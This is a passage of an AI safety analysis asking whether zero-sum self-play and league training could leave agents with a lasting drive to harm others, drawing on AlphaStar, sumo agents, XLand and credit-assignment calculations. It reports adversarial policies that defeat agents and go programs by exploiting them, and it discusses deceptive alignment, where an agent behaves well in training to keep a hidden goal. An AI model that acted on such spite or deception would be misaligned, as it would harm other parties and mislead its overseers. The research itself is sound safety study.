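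The middle row is the most relevant to a drive to harm, because students there marked each other down by almost one envelope even though the ratings didn't affect anyone's pay. Carpenter and colleagues suggest this was an emotional response to competition. They may be right, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), and the low ratings neither cost the raters money nor took any from their targets. Even when ratings counted, and the best way to win was to report zero for every rival, only nine of about 280 reports were zero.

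Another experiment in Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey comes closer to isolating the wish to be ahead. Participants received a fixed wage and learned how they ranked, and some could spend resources to impair others' performance. They did so even though their rank earned them no money. This is evidence against pure self-interest, but either a wish to be ahead or a wish to see others fail could explain the sabotage.

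Evidence from sport mainly shows that people sabotage more when winning brings a larger reward or sabotage carries a smaller penalty. Fouls increased in Spanish football after the league raised the reward for a win, and penalized tactics increased in judo after a 2009 rule change let fighters commit one without penalty. Most of this evidence concerns what Chowdhury and Gürtler call sabotage, which people commit for a material benefit, rather than nastiness, which need not bring one. These experiments weren't designed to test whether the hostility lasts beyond the contest.

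### Selecting the best of a population

Developers shape agents by selection as well as by reward. In population-based selection, a developer trains many agents side by side and periodically replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. Macé and colleagues point out that if the developer keeps the agent with the highest score, an agent can improve its chance of being kept by lowering the others' scores.

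Biologists have studied a similar process using the idea of an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, which no single player can beat by deviating once everyone else plays it. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, showed that in finite populations such strategies are "spiteful", meaning they lower competitors' payoffs as well as raising the player's own. The smaller the population, the more spiteful they are. Selection depends on how a player's payoff compares with the average of its competitors, and by the same 1/(n − 1) effect, harming one competitor lowers that average noticeably only when the population is small.

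In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer applied the idea to companies. A firm that gives up some profit can still outlast its rivals if its choice reduces their profits more than its own.

The incentive to harm opponents depends on the size of the group that selection compares, which can be much larger than the group that plays together. *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (Ireland, 2006) analyzes the case of N players divided into separate games of n players each. A deviant's score is compared with the average of all N − 1 others, but its actions affect only the n − 1 in its own game. If 100 agents play in fours, each opponent's score therefore has a weight of 1/99 instead of 1/3, and an agent that gives up 1 point to lower an opponent's score by 5 ends up worse off.

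Ireland applies the result to firms that choose how much to produce. Extra output lowers the market price, which hurts the other firms in that market. Suppose each market has two firms, and a 1% rise in price cuts demand by 2%. When selection compares firms across very many such markets, the stable outcome is ordinary profit-seeking, and the markup over cost is 25% of the price. The markup falls to about 17% with two markets, and to zero when the two firms in one market are compared only with each other.

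Another of Ireland's examples shows how much can depend on the selection rule. Four players in two separate pairs each earn 2. One of them switches to a strategy that leaves it with −1 and its opponent with −10. The other three now average −2, which is less than the player that switched, so its strategy could spread. Ireland doubts that real firms would copy a competitor that is losing money. A developer who kept the winner of each pair would keep this agent, because −1 beats −10, but one who kept only the highest scorer of all four would not, because both players in the other pair still have 2.

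Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, find a similar contrast in evolutionary models. The standard model, which measures success against the whole population, rules out the evolution of spite, so they propose one in which selection depends on the outcomes of local encounters. Similarly, if a developer selects among 100 agents by total points across the population, the agents have little reason to harm single opponents. They have much more reason to do so if the developer selects by matches won. This is true even if each agent's own training reward is its absolute score, because selection adds a separate pressure. But absolute scores don't remove the incentive if the agents compete for a fixed total, because more points for one agent then mean fewer for the others.

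"Spite" in this literature describes a strategy's effect on payoffs, not its motive. Even the biological use of the word is disputed. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie question whether indiscriminate harm in small populations is really spiteful. A strategy that gains from its rivals' losses could simply be selfish. Likewise, if selection favoured a trained agent for harming others, its behaviour could come from rank-seeking or a rule of thumb as easily as from a motive to harm.

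### What has to be in place for an agent to learn sabotage

Above all, the agent needs an action that can interfere with its rival. The coding agents A and B from the first section competed for +1 and −1. If they worked on separate machines, A could win only by writing better programs, but on a shared server it could also win by corrupting B's files. Some methods for training language models compare each answer's score with the average score of its group, which resembles the relative payoff above, but no answer in the group can make another one worse.

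The agent must also try the action during training, because trial and error can't reinforce an action the agent never takes. An agent that picks moves at random will soon bump into an opponent, but it is unlikely to discover a ten-step plan to corrupt a file unless some of the early steps also earn reward. A language model may rely less on chance, since it may already know about sabotage from human writing.

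The benefit of an attack must also exceed the attacker's own loss by enough for training to detect it. In the group of four, giving up 1 point to make an opponent lose 5 gains the attacker only 0.67 points. If luck moves scores by dozens of points, the training algorithm may need many games to detect such a small advantage. The advantage shrinks further in larger groups, though higher stakes or a rival just ahead can increase it.

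In laboratory contests that Chowdhury and Gürtler review, people retaliated against saboteurs, and the threat of retaliation discouraged sabotage. This deterrent works only if players can identify the attacker and will meet again. It can also backfire. In another experiment, players who could answer retaliation with more retaliation escalated to the worst possible outcome for everyone.

Even when all these conditions hold, a ranking reward favours sabotage only where it improves the agent's standing. An agent loses reward every time it gives up some of its own score to attack a hopelessly beaten rival in a winner-take-all game, or gives up a lot of its score to do little damage to one rival in a group of twenty. Training should weaken such habits if the agent encounters these situations often. But if it meets only close contests between a few players, attacking whenever it can earns the same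 reward as attacking only when that improves its standing.

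## What self-play and league training teach

A policy learns only from the situations it encounters, and in self-play its opponents create most of those situations. The schemes below all reward an agent for winning and penalize it for losing, but they differ mainly in which opponents it has to beat.

### How the schemes choose opponents

In plain self-play, an agent plays against its own latest version. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for two learners, in which one policy stays frozen while the other adapts to it, and then they swap. Zhang and colleagues explain that plain self-play works well if an agent that beats an opponent also beats everyone that opponent can beat. Otherwise the agent can get stuck in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

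One remedy is to keep old copies of the opponent and train against those too. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) tested this with simulated sumo wrestlers. Humanoid wrestlers trained against only the latest version of their opponent won 25% of their matches against wrestlers trained on other selections of versions. Those trained against random versions from the more recent half of the opponent's history won 63%. For four-legged "ant" wrestlers, sampling from the whole history worked best.

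In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past moves. In the penalty-kick game, a keeper who has seen mostly left kicks dives left, so the kicker does better by shooting right. Over many rounds the kicker's record settles at half left and half right, which is the maximin mixture. In two-player zero-sum games the averages always converge to a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A learning program can approximate fictitious play by drawing its opponents evenly from all its past copies.

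Sampling past opponents evenly wastes many games on those the agent already beats almost every time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), the technical paper on AlphaStar, therefore introduced *prioritized* fictitious self-play. This method gives each past opponent the weight (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and a larger p concentrates play on the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 2 and the agent beats three old copies 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays about 1%, 28% and 71% of its games against them. An alternative weight, x(1 − x), favors opponents near the agent's own level and would give 18%, 50% and 32%.

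Vinyals and colleagues compared the schemes in a simplified version of the StarCraft training. The last column shows how well an agent did, on average over training, against the past version of itself that it did worst against.

| Opponents during training | Strength rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
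| Past versions, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a strong agent that could no longer beat some earlier versions of itself. Fictitious play reduced this problem but learned much more slowly. A mixture of the two did best on both measures.

For the full game, DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong agents. It trained a league of twelve agents at once and added frozen copies of them to the pool of opponents during training.

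| Learning agents | Opponents | Return to their starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players (prioritized), 15% past exploiters and players they can no longer beat | Never |
| 3 main exploiters | Current main agents, or their older copies while the exploiter is losing badly | Each time a copy joins the pool |
| 6 league exploiters | All past players (prioritized) | One time in four when a copy joins the pool |

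All twelve AlphaStar agents received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They began as imitators of human players, and training penalized them for drifting too far from human play. Some also received extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. An aggressive opening by AlphaStar could therefore come from the people it imitated as easily as from competitive training.

The exploiters made the main agents stronger. In the simplified setup, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A main exploiter's job is to find whatever defeats a few particular opponents, but it gets no extra reward for being vicious. It receives the ordinary reward for winning, which is the same whether it wants to win or wants to see those opponents lose.

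The league created almost 900 players over 44 days. They used many different strategies, but in every match each player gained exactly what its opponent lost. Facing so many players can make a policy's skills more general. But because the matches include no bystanders, the policy gets no practice at distinguishing them from opponents.

### Which skills carried over

The sumo agents learned a skill that was useful outside their game. The winner received +1,000 and the loser −1,000. For the first 10–15% of training, the agents also received small rewards for things like standing up and staying near the center, which then faded to zero. They learned to charge, to knock opponents down with their heads, and to step aside at the edge of the ring so that a charging opponent missed, though they received no reward specifically for these moves.

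Bansal and colleagues then put a sumo agent alone in the arena and pushed it with simulated wind, which it had never encountered. They compared it with an agent trained only to walk, counting how many steps each lasted, up to 500. In the weakest wind, the sumo agent lasted 372 steps on average and the walker 179. In the strongest, they lasted 123 and 95. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a summary for general readers, describes the walkers as falling over immediately, which exaggerates the difference.

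So balance carried over. The test couldn't show whether aggression did too, because the arena had no opponent to attack and the researchers set the inputs that normally describe the opponent to zero.

Another of their games hints at why these agents interfere with each other. Two agents start face to face and race to reach the opposite side first. The four-legged agents learned to block their opponents and topple them with their legs, while the humanoids mostly tried to avoid each other and ran. The reward was the same for both, so interference seems to have depended on whether it was a practical way to win with a given body. This is consistent with harm being only a means to winning, although training runs also differed by chance.

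In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) studied a team game of hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders received +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and seekers received the opposite. The agents received no reward for touching objects.

After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. After another 10 million, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them before the seekers could move. The seekers eventually learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

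The hiders began reliably locking away the ramps, depriving the seekers of tools, only after the seekers had learned to use ramps. This timing is some evidence of defence rather than hostility, because hiders with a general tendency to obstruct might have locked the ramps earlier. But the hiders may simply have taken a long time to discover the move.

Baker and colleagues retrained these agents on five new tasks to see which learned skills they could reuse, and compared them with agents starting from scratch and agents previously trained to explore. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks, which involved returning to a remembered place, locking boxes in a hidden order, and moving boxes to marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents trained to explore at counting hidden boxes.

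The fifth task was to build a shelter around an object, which resembles what hiders do in every game, but the hide-and-seek agents learned it slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents mostly carried over a way of representing the scene, and that the building skill was too entangled with the rest of the policy to reuse. Training can therefore reward a behavior millions of times without making it a general habit. But these tasks measured how fast an agent learned something new, and none involved another agent that it could help or hurt.

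### What failed when the opponent or game changed

What the agents learned about their opponents carried over to new situations much less well than their balance did. Bansal and colleagues found that after very long training, agents became good at beating the opponents they had trained with but did worse against others, including ones that differed only in their random starting point. Training several policies together helped the humanoids but made little difference to the four-legged agents.

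In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues deliberately looked for such weaknesses. They froze the agents that Bansal and colleagues had released, then trained adversaries against them with winning as the only reward. The adversaries needed less than 3% as much training as their victims had received.

In one game, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of games, while an adversarial one won 86% without ever standing up. The adversary lay on the floor in a contorted position, and the sight of it made the runner fall. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversary 99% of the time but lost 78% of its games to the normal blocker. An opponent that lay limp won less than 1% of games against the normal runner, so the adversary's particular movements mattered.

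This adversary earned reward only when another agent failed, which is about as direct a reward for harm as a training scheme can give. It learned a very specific method, which depended on what made the runner lose. Its trick worked on runners that could see it and reacted badly to that particular sight. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner to resist the trick, they could train a new adversary that won by physically getting in the way.

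Superhuman go programs have similar weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that beat KataGo more than 97% of the time by luring it into serious blunders rather than by playing go well. The attack also worked on other go programs, and human experts could learn to use it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses, including repeated training against new attackers. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Self-play can therefore make a policy very strong against opponents like itself but leave it poorly prepared for what other opponents might do.

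*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later added opponent modeling to AlphaStar's league so that an agent responds more to what its opponent is doing during the game. In language models, *MARSHAL* (2025) found that self-play generalized better than training against fixed expert opponents.

A change of game is harder still. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, used one method for all three but started from scratch for each, so it couldn't carry skills or motives from one game to another. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists the transfer of concepts between games as an open question about self-play. Games with more than two sides have also had less attention. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes with a simulator that supports free-for-all play, where the ranking incentives from the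 previous section could arise, but leaves learning in that setting to future work.

### Harm that earns nothing

Most of these agents never had a chance to harm someone without gaining from it, so the experiments provide evidence about their skills but little about their motives. In StarCraft, for example, a player loses when all its buildings are gone, so destroying the opponent's buildings helps an agent win until the game ends.

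A Go player who is certain to win can still harm the opponent pointlessly by taking more points. AlphaGo tended to settle for narrow wins instead. This is only weak evidence against a drive to harm opponents, because the program chose moves for their chance of winning, and any other preference would have had little opportunity to affect its play.

The sumo rules accidentally contained a better test. Both wrestlers received −1,000 for a draw, so the game wasn't quite zero-sum. Gleave and colleagues mention that a match also counted as a draw if a wrestler fell before its opponent had touched it. A wrestler about to lose could therefore throw itself to the ground before being touched. It would still receive −1,000, but its opponent would receive −1,000 instead of +1,000.

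A self-interested wrestler has no reason to do this, but one with any positive spite weight does, and so does one that wants to avoid being behind. When Bansal and colleagues compared humanoid wrestlers, between 8% and 28% of matches in each pairing had no winner. That figure alone can't show whether losing wrestlers were spoiling their opponents' wins, since many draws could be accidents or timeouts. Gleave and colleagues, who were studying a different question, changed the rule so that a wrestler who fell first lost, which removed the opportunity to spoil a win this way.

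The same rule helps to explain the most reckless aggression in these experiments. An adversary in sumo can't lie down without losing, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of its victims fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. The victim had trained under rules that made a draw as bad as a defeat, so it gained nothing by waiting, and a desperate attack could only help. It kept attacking this new kind of opponent even though attacking now usually led to defeat. But it was still in the sumo ring, where both self-interest and a learned routine would make it attack.

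The closest thing to a direct test comes from XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that DeepMind filled with automatically generated games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that trained on about 700,000 of these games. Each player has a goal, such as holding a purple sphere, and receives a reward of 1 for every moment the goal is met. Players can't see each other's goals. Some games are fully competitive, some are fully cooperative, and many are in between, so another player's loss helps an agent in some games and hurts it in others, unlike in AlphaStar's league.

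These agents handled new games far better than their predecessors. They scored in every test task that a person could complete, and could play forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that they had not seen in training. They were worse at influencing other players. In one task, an agent had to lead a player that was following it onto a particular floor, and it failed every time until it had about half an hour of extra training on that task.

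Stooke and colleagues also tested how the agents treated each other. In one game, an agent needed to place either of two spheres on a certain floor, while another agent wanted one of those spheres. The spheres were equally far from the floor, so the only reason to prefer the uncontested one was to avoid a conflict. When agents played against copies of themselves, those with more training chose the uncontested sphere more often, even though this did not increase their average reward in that game.

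An agent with a harm drive should instead have moved towards the sphere that the other agent wanted, so the result is evidence against a harm drive in these agents. It is much weaker evidence about zero-sum training, because the agents also earned rewards in XLand games where players could succeed together. The agents may have learned that fights over objects tend to waste time.

In a version of Chicken, where each player can cooperate or try to dominate the other, agents cooperated more with copies of themselves as training went on, but they tended to dominate opponents taken from very early in training. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation is harder with a partner that isn't capable of it. Self-interest would also explain the pattern, since domination brings the most reward against a player that can't resist, so the pattern isn't a sign of spite.

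One habit did lead the agents to harm players that might have been no threat. Some agents carried a gadget that removed another player from the world for three seconds and sent it back to its starting point. They used it on players holding an object related to the agent's own goal, whatever those players intended to do with it. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, since an agent can't see other players' goals and they often compete for the same objects. But a player that was only passing by with the object would also be sent back, even though the agent had no interest in its loss.

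## The case that rewarded harm becomes a lasting motive

The strongest case that training creates a drive to harm opponents is based on how updates change the network. In a zero-sum game, the system is rewarded only when its opponent loses. The update then strengthens the computations that led to the reward, and some of those may have served to make the opponent lose. The strengthened computations stay in the network after training ends and continue to determine its actions.

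### Reward as something that changes the agent

The shaping account treats reward as an event that changes the agent, rather than as something the agent wants, like a salary. Suppose an engineer presses a button each time a robot drops litter into a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to repeat what led up to it, such as spotting litter and heading for the bin. If the robot later finds out how the button works, it has no particular reason to grab the button, because the presses never strengthened a habit of grabbing buttons. It will also keep putting litter in the bin after the engineer has gone home.

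*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, summarizes an essay in which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner apply this idea to people. They describe human values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. For example, when a friend smiles, the brain's reward system reinforces the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke. Those thoughts then carry more weight next time, and the person ends up with a lasting pull towards friendship. When several shards are active at once, they compete to influence what the person does.

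A game-playing agent's rewards also follow particular plans, such as trapping a queen or wrecking a base, though it gets no social rewards like a friend's smile. If thousands of successful plans share a feature, training gives that feature some credit each time. In a zero-sum game, every successful plan makes the other side worse off.

Training that selects agents for high reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, so agents may come to want those things rather than reward itself. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people want food, company and sex much more than copies of their genes. Reward-seeking is still a serious alternative outcome, especially in language models, which have read about rewards and graders before this training begins.

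### Splitting the credit for a win

A small calculation shows how an agent could acquire a motive to harm even if no one specifically rewards harm. Suppose an agent can detect three features of a move's likely result, "my score rises", "my opponent's score falls" and "I win". The agent gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features that each move would bring about. If one of two moves has a total higher by d, the agent chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 50% when d is 0, 88% when d is 2 and 99.8% when d is 6.

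In training, the agent chooses between a good move, which has all three features and earns +1, and a bad move, which has none and earns −1. A policy-gradient method changes each weight in proportion to its effect on expected reward. If p is the current probability of the good move, the expected reward is 2p − 1, and the change in each weight is proportional to

2p(1 − p) × (the feature's value in the good move − its value in the bad move).

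The difference in brackets is 1 for every feature, so all three weights rise by the same amount at every step. If they start at zero, the agent makes good moves 99.8% of the time once each weight reaches 2.

Many other sets of weights would produce the same play. The four agents below all choose the good move 99.8% of the time. The last three columns show how often each would damage the other party in situations that never came up in training.

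| Weights on own gain, harm and winning | Damage, or do nothing | Damage, or earn a point | Damage and come first, or earn a point and stay second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0, 0 | 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0, 6, 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 0, 0, 6 | 50% | 50% | 99.8% |
| 2, 2, 2 | 88% | 50% | 88% |

A figure of 50% means the agent has no preference. The first agent is self-interested, the second has a harm drive, and the third is a rank-seeker. The fourth, produced by training from zero, harms the other party 88% of the time when it gains nothing by doing so. Its harm weight grew only because the opponent lost whenever the agent was rewarded.

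All four agents earn the same reward, so the reward can't favor one over another. But the update rule must still assign credit, and here it gives harm a third of it.

The table applies only if the network represents "his score falls" the same way on a company server as it did in the game. If the network ties that weight to the game's scoreboard, the harm is limited to the game.

### What decides the split

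An even split is a special case. Suppose the agent starts with a weight of 3 on its own score and 0 on the other two features. It needs only 3 more in total to reach 99.8%, so it ends with a weight of 4 on its own score and 1 on each of the others. It still does free damage 73% of the time, but when it must choose between doing damage and earning a point, it takes the point 95% of the time. Its spite weight β, which here is the harm weight divided by the weight on its own score, has risen from 0 to 0.25 even though the reward never depended on β.

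An agent's slight reluctance to harm is more likely to survive training if the agent has little left to learn. If the weights start at 3, −1 and 0, training adds 1⅓ to each, so the −1, a slight reluctance to harm, becomes ⅓, a slight preference for it. If they start at 7, −1 and 0, the agent already plays well, so the updates are tiny and the reluctance remains. On this account, an agent that learns a game by competing is more at risk of acquiring a motive to harm than one that was already good at the game.

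Features that a network can represent easily also get more of the credit. If "his score falls" registers only half as strongly as the other two, its weight grows half as fast and each unit of weight has half the effect. It therefore has a quarter as much influence as either of the others, and free damage falls from 88% to 66%.

Real networks split credit unevenly too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, whose color and shape always led to reward together. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which one each agent reached first. They used some of the pairs to give each object a score, and these scores predicted which object the agents favored in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally affected the choices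 more than color did.

Some agents also went through a second stage of training with a different goal, and they still valued what they had learned to value in the first. When the two goals had a feature in common, the agents placed much less value on the new part. Likewise, in the calculation above, the agent that already valued its own score ended with a harm weight of 1 instead of 2. An agent that first learns to raise its score in solitary tasks should therefore pick up less spite from later games than one that starts with the games. This is an extrapolation, because the mazes contained no other agents to harm.

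So far the motives' effects have been added together, but the motives might instead compete for control of each decision. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* analyzes that case. Each motive has some probability of controlling a decision, and a training update strengthens it in proportion to that probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. If two motives earn equal reward, the one that starts with the higher probability increases its lead.

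Suppose an agent initially follows useless habits 80% of the time, pursues its own gain 15% of the time and pursues its opponent's loss 5% of the time. Both motives always earn the reward, and the habits never do. Under Geodesic's equations, by the time the agent succeeds in 99% of its games, it pursues its own gain about 96.5% of the time and its opponent's loss about 2.5% of the time. Swapping the two motives' starting shares also swaps their final shares, but a developer watching the success rate would see no difference between the two runs. Chance can also favor one of two evenly matched motives, because training uses a limited sample of games. Geodesic warns that these mathematical models don't prove that language models behave the same way.

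If motives do compete like this, the case for a harm drive is weaker than the even split suggests. Human writing is full of people who want to win or get ahead, and presumably has fewer who want a stranger to lose for its own sake. If a harm motive is therefore rare at the start of training, it would remain rare.

### Four routes to spite

The calculation illustrates what Macé and colleagues call spite as a direct proxy for reward. This route is more relevant to zero-sum training than their other three because it works even if opponents never find out about the agent's motives or react to them. It only requires training in which harming others is the best thing to do.

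Harm is also useful as a proxy because it gives early feedback. The result is known only at the end of the game, so a network that must judge moves along the way needs something it can detect sooner. A beginner at chess can't tell who is winning after ten moves, but can see that the opponent has lost a knight. Damage to the opponent is therefore one candidate, although the safety of the network's own pieces is just as easy to detect.

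The same example also shows a weakness in the argument, because taking a knight sometimes loses the game. When it does, the harm feature is present without a win, and the penalty lowers that feature's weight. A strong player learns to take material only when that helps it win. The opponent's final defeat always comes with reward, but its smaller losses along the way do not always, so long training should weaken an indiscriminate motive to do damage. This effect would be much smaller if the developer rewarded the margin of victory, because every point taken from the opponent would then add to the reward.

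Spite can also be useful because other agents know about it. In the earlier dispute over 100 units, where each side could expect 30 from a fight, a self-interested agent prefers any share above 30 to fighting. A spiteful agent with β = 0.5 refuses anything below about 43. An opponent that knows this has to offer more, so the spiteful agent can earn more reward without fighting. Macé and colleagues call this a commitment device.

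A lasting motive to harm opponents can't arise from two-player zero-sum games, because spite doesn't change how the agent plays and the players have no deal that it could improve. Macé and colleagues expect the motive to arise in games like Chicken, where each player has more reason to give way the surer it is that the other won't. The motive also depends on opponents being able to see it. Macé and colleagues cite models in which selection doesn't favor any concern for others' payoffs, kind or spiteful, if nobody can observe it.

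An AI system could also learn spite from people. If it imitates someone who often retaliates without gaining anything, a motive to retaliate will predict that person's behavior well. Macé and colleagues cite experiments in which people take revenge on partners they know they won't meet again, and mention that negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict with the other side's. A language model learns from such examples before it plays any games, so this route may matter mostly because it raises the harm weight the model has when competitive training starts.

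The fourth route covers other failures of generalization. Suppose agents learn to cooperate until somebody cheats and then to punish the cheat forever. If the threat works, nobody cheats in training, so the agents never carry out the punishment and are never penalized for its harshness. Macé and colleagues add that a plain wish to punish may be simpler for a network to learn than a calculation of how much punishment would deter. But that would produce vengefulness, which is narrower than a general drive to harm others.

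### Whether an early motive lasts

If a network does learn a motive to make opponents lose, whether the motive survives a long training run depends on how much the network's history matters. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes between high and low path-dependence. Training is highly path-dependent if runs that differ in their early details can produce very different models. With low path-dependence, similar training processes produce much the same model, roughly the simplest one that fits the data.

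There is evidence for both high and low path-dependence. Copies of the language model BERT that were trained further on identical data sometimes generalized in completely different ways. But networks learning arithmetic can perform poorly for a long time and then learn exactly the right algorithm. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path-dependence and regarded the two kinds as ends of a continuum.

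Macé and colleagues describe how a motive could last if path-dependence is high. The agent starts with a loose collection of motives that help it earn reward, and these later form a fairly coherent goal. By then the agent understands its training well enough to see that earning high reward is the best way to get that goal safely into the world. From then on it performs well whatever its goal is, so further training has little to correct. A motive to harm opponents lasts if the agent has it when the goal forms and the goal preserves it.

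A developer who wants to prevent this must be able to predict which motives a training process will produce. Brown and Young made some progress by building a model with only a few variables that predicts an agent's choices between unfamiliar objects from its training history. The model also worked for types of training history they had not used to build it. But a preference for crosses over rings is much easier to track than an attitude to other agents.

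The developer must also predict whether the final goal will be more or less spiteful than it would otherwise have been. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that anyone can predict final goals from early motives. *Niceness is unnatural* makes this argument about kindness, which Soares expects to "get shredded under reflection". An agent that examines its own motives will find conflicts and try to resolve them, and small differences in how it does so can greatly change what it finally wants.

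One of Soares's examples applies directly to spite. Someone greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but has a faint doubt about it, and on reflection gives it up, even though the enjoyment was by far the stronger feeling. Soares also argues that an agent can get the benefits of kindness by other means, such as a reputation for honesty. Likewise, an agent can win every game without spite, and on reflection might replace a crude wish to hurt opponents with a calculation of what wins.

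One reply is that an agent that judges plans by whether opponents lose would judge a plan to drop that motive the same way, and would reject it because fewer opponents would lose. This reply works only if the motive is active while the agent reflects on itself, and a motive that training strengthened during games might not be. Soares's objection isn't reassuring either, because if early motives don't predict the final goal, a spiteful goal could also develop from motives that looked harmless. Macé and colleagues think the debate is too undeveloped to support a strong conclusion either way.

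If path-dependence is low, an agent's early motives have little effect on its final ones. In that case, Macé and colleagues suggest, the agent might instead adopt some natural extension of its training objective. If the objective was to score highest in a group, that extension could be spiteful.

This version of the argument seems weaker, because "come first" is a more obvious extension of such an objective than "make the others lose", and it leads to rank-seeking. But it is hard to guess what will be simplest for a network. In an example from Hubinger, networks that could have told objects apart by color or by shape always used color, whereas Brown and Young's maze agents relied more on shape.

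This version also assumes that networks have no bias towards *deceptive alignment*, in which an agent with some other goal behaves well in training only so that it can pursue that goal later. If they have that bias, the choice of training games may have little influence on the agent's goal.

Macé and colleagues call it "very unclear" how the goals of a misaligned system would relate to anything developers can change. They still work on spite, partly because current knowledge doesn't rule out shaping those goals and partly because some precautions may take little effort. Better measurements would help. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, and notes that qualitative arguments still dominate the subject.

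### Where the argument is strongest

The argument is most convincing when the agent can see what its opponents gain and lose. Macé and colleagues expect motives that depend on others' preferences to be more likely when those preferences are easier to observe. An agent that sees both scores can detect a fall in its opponent's score as easily as a rise in its own, but an agent that sees only its own score has to infer the opponent's loss, so the harm feature gets less credit.

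But a scoreboard exists only in the game, so a drive to harm others can extend beyond the game only if the network has learned a goal closer to "the other party is worse off". Macé and colleagues say they might stop trying to influence early motives if networks did not learn motives of this kind even after extensive training in games where players' interests partly conflict.

Training on many different games makes a general motive to harm opponents more likely. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to compare a pattern of reasoning that works across environments with skills specific to each one. The model is about reward-seeking, but *Physics of RL* notes that much of the discussion would also apply to other patterns that help in a large enough share of training. Practice in one environment strengthens the general pattern in the others. If every other game gets a tenth of the effect that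 the practiced game gets, the pattern grows 1.2 times as fast with three games as with one, and 34.5 times as fast with 336, the number in GameSmith. With enough variety, the pattern can outcompete the specific skills even if it starts out very rare, provided that it is useful and carries over at least as well as they do. *Physics of RL* cautions against taking the model's details too seriously. Variety also strengthens reward-seeking and the wish to win, which are useful in just as many games.

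Training strengthens harm more than other motives only if harm is what the rewarded outcomes have in common while other features vary. An agent with no score of its own comes close to this case. One example is the adversary in the earlier experiments, which earned reward only when a frozen opponent failed. Removing "my score rises" from the calculation leaves two features with a weight of 3 each, and the agent does free damage 95% of the time.

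The argument weakens quickly once training includes choices in which harm doesn't earn reward. Macé and colleagues suggest replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and giving agents some reward for benefiting others. Suppose a developer takes the agent with weights of 2, 2 and 2, adds choices between earning a point and damaging the other party, and rewards only the point. Each update raises the weight on the agent's own score and lowers the harm weight by the same amount. When the agent takes the point 99.8% of the time, its weights are 5, −1 and 2. They still add up to 6, so it plays the zero-sum game exactly as well as before. But when damaging the other party wouldn't affect its own score, it now does so 27% of the time instead of 88%.

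## The case that only game-bound strategies are learned

A policy can win millions of games without learning anything that would lead it to harm someone outside them. In the earlier calculation, a harm feature received a third of the credit for each win. The calculation relied on the assumptions that the network has such a feature, that the feature also affects behavior outside the game, and that nothing else in training displaces it. Any of these assumptions can be false. Language models give a further reason for doubt, because they have already learned what a game is before they play one.

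### Winning without a concept of anyone's welfare

A go program takes in the positions of the stones and puts out a move and an estimate of its chance of winning. It has to anticipate the opponent's replies, but it can do that without any idea that a game goes well or badly *for someone*. Cruelty requires that idea as much as kindness does, because a program with no notion of another party's interests can't aim to frustrate or serve them. So even if go can't teach a program kindness, because no move helps both players, it doesn't follow that go teaches it cruelty.

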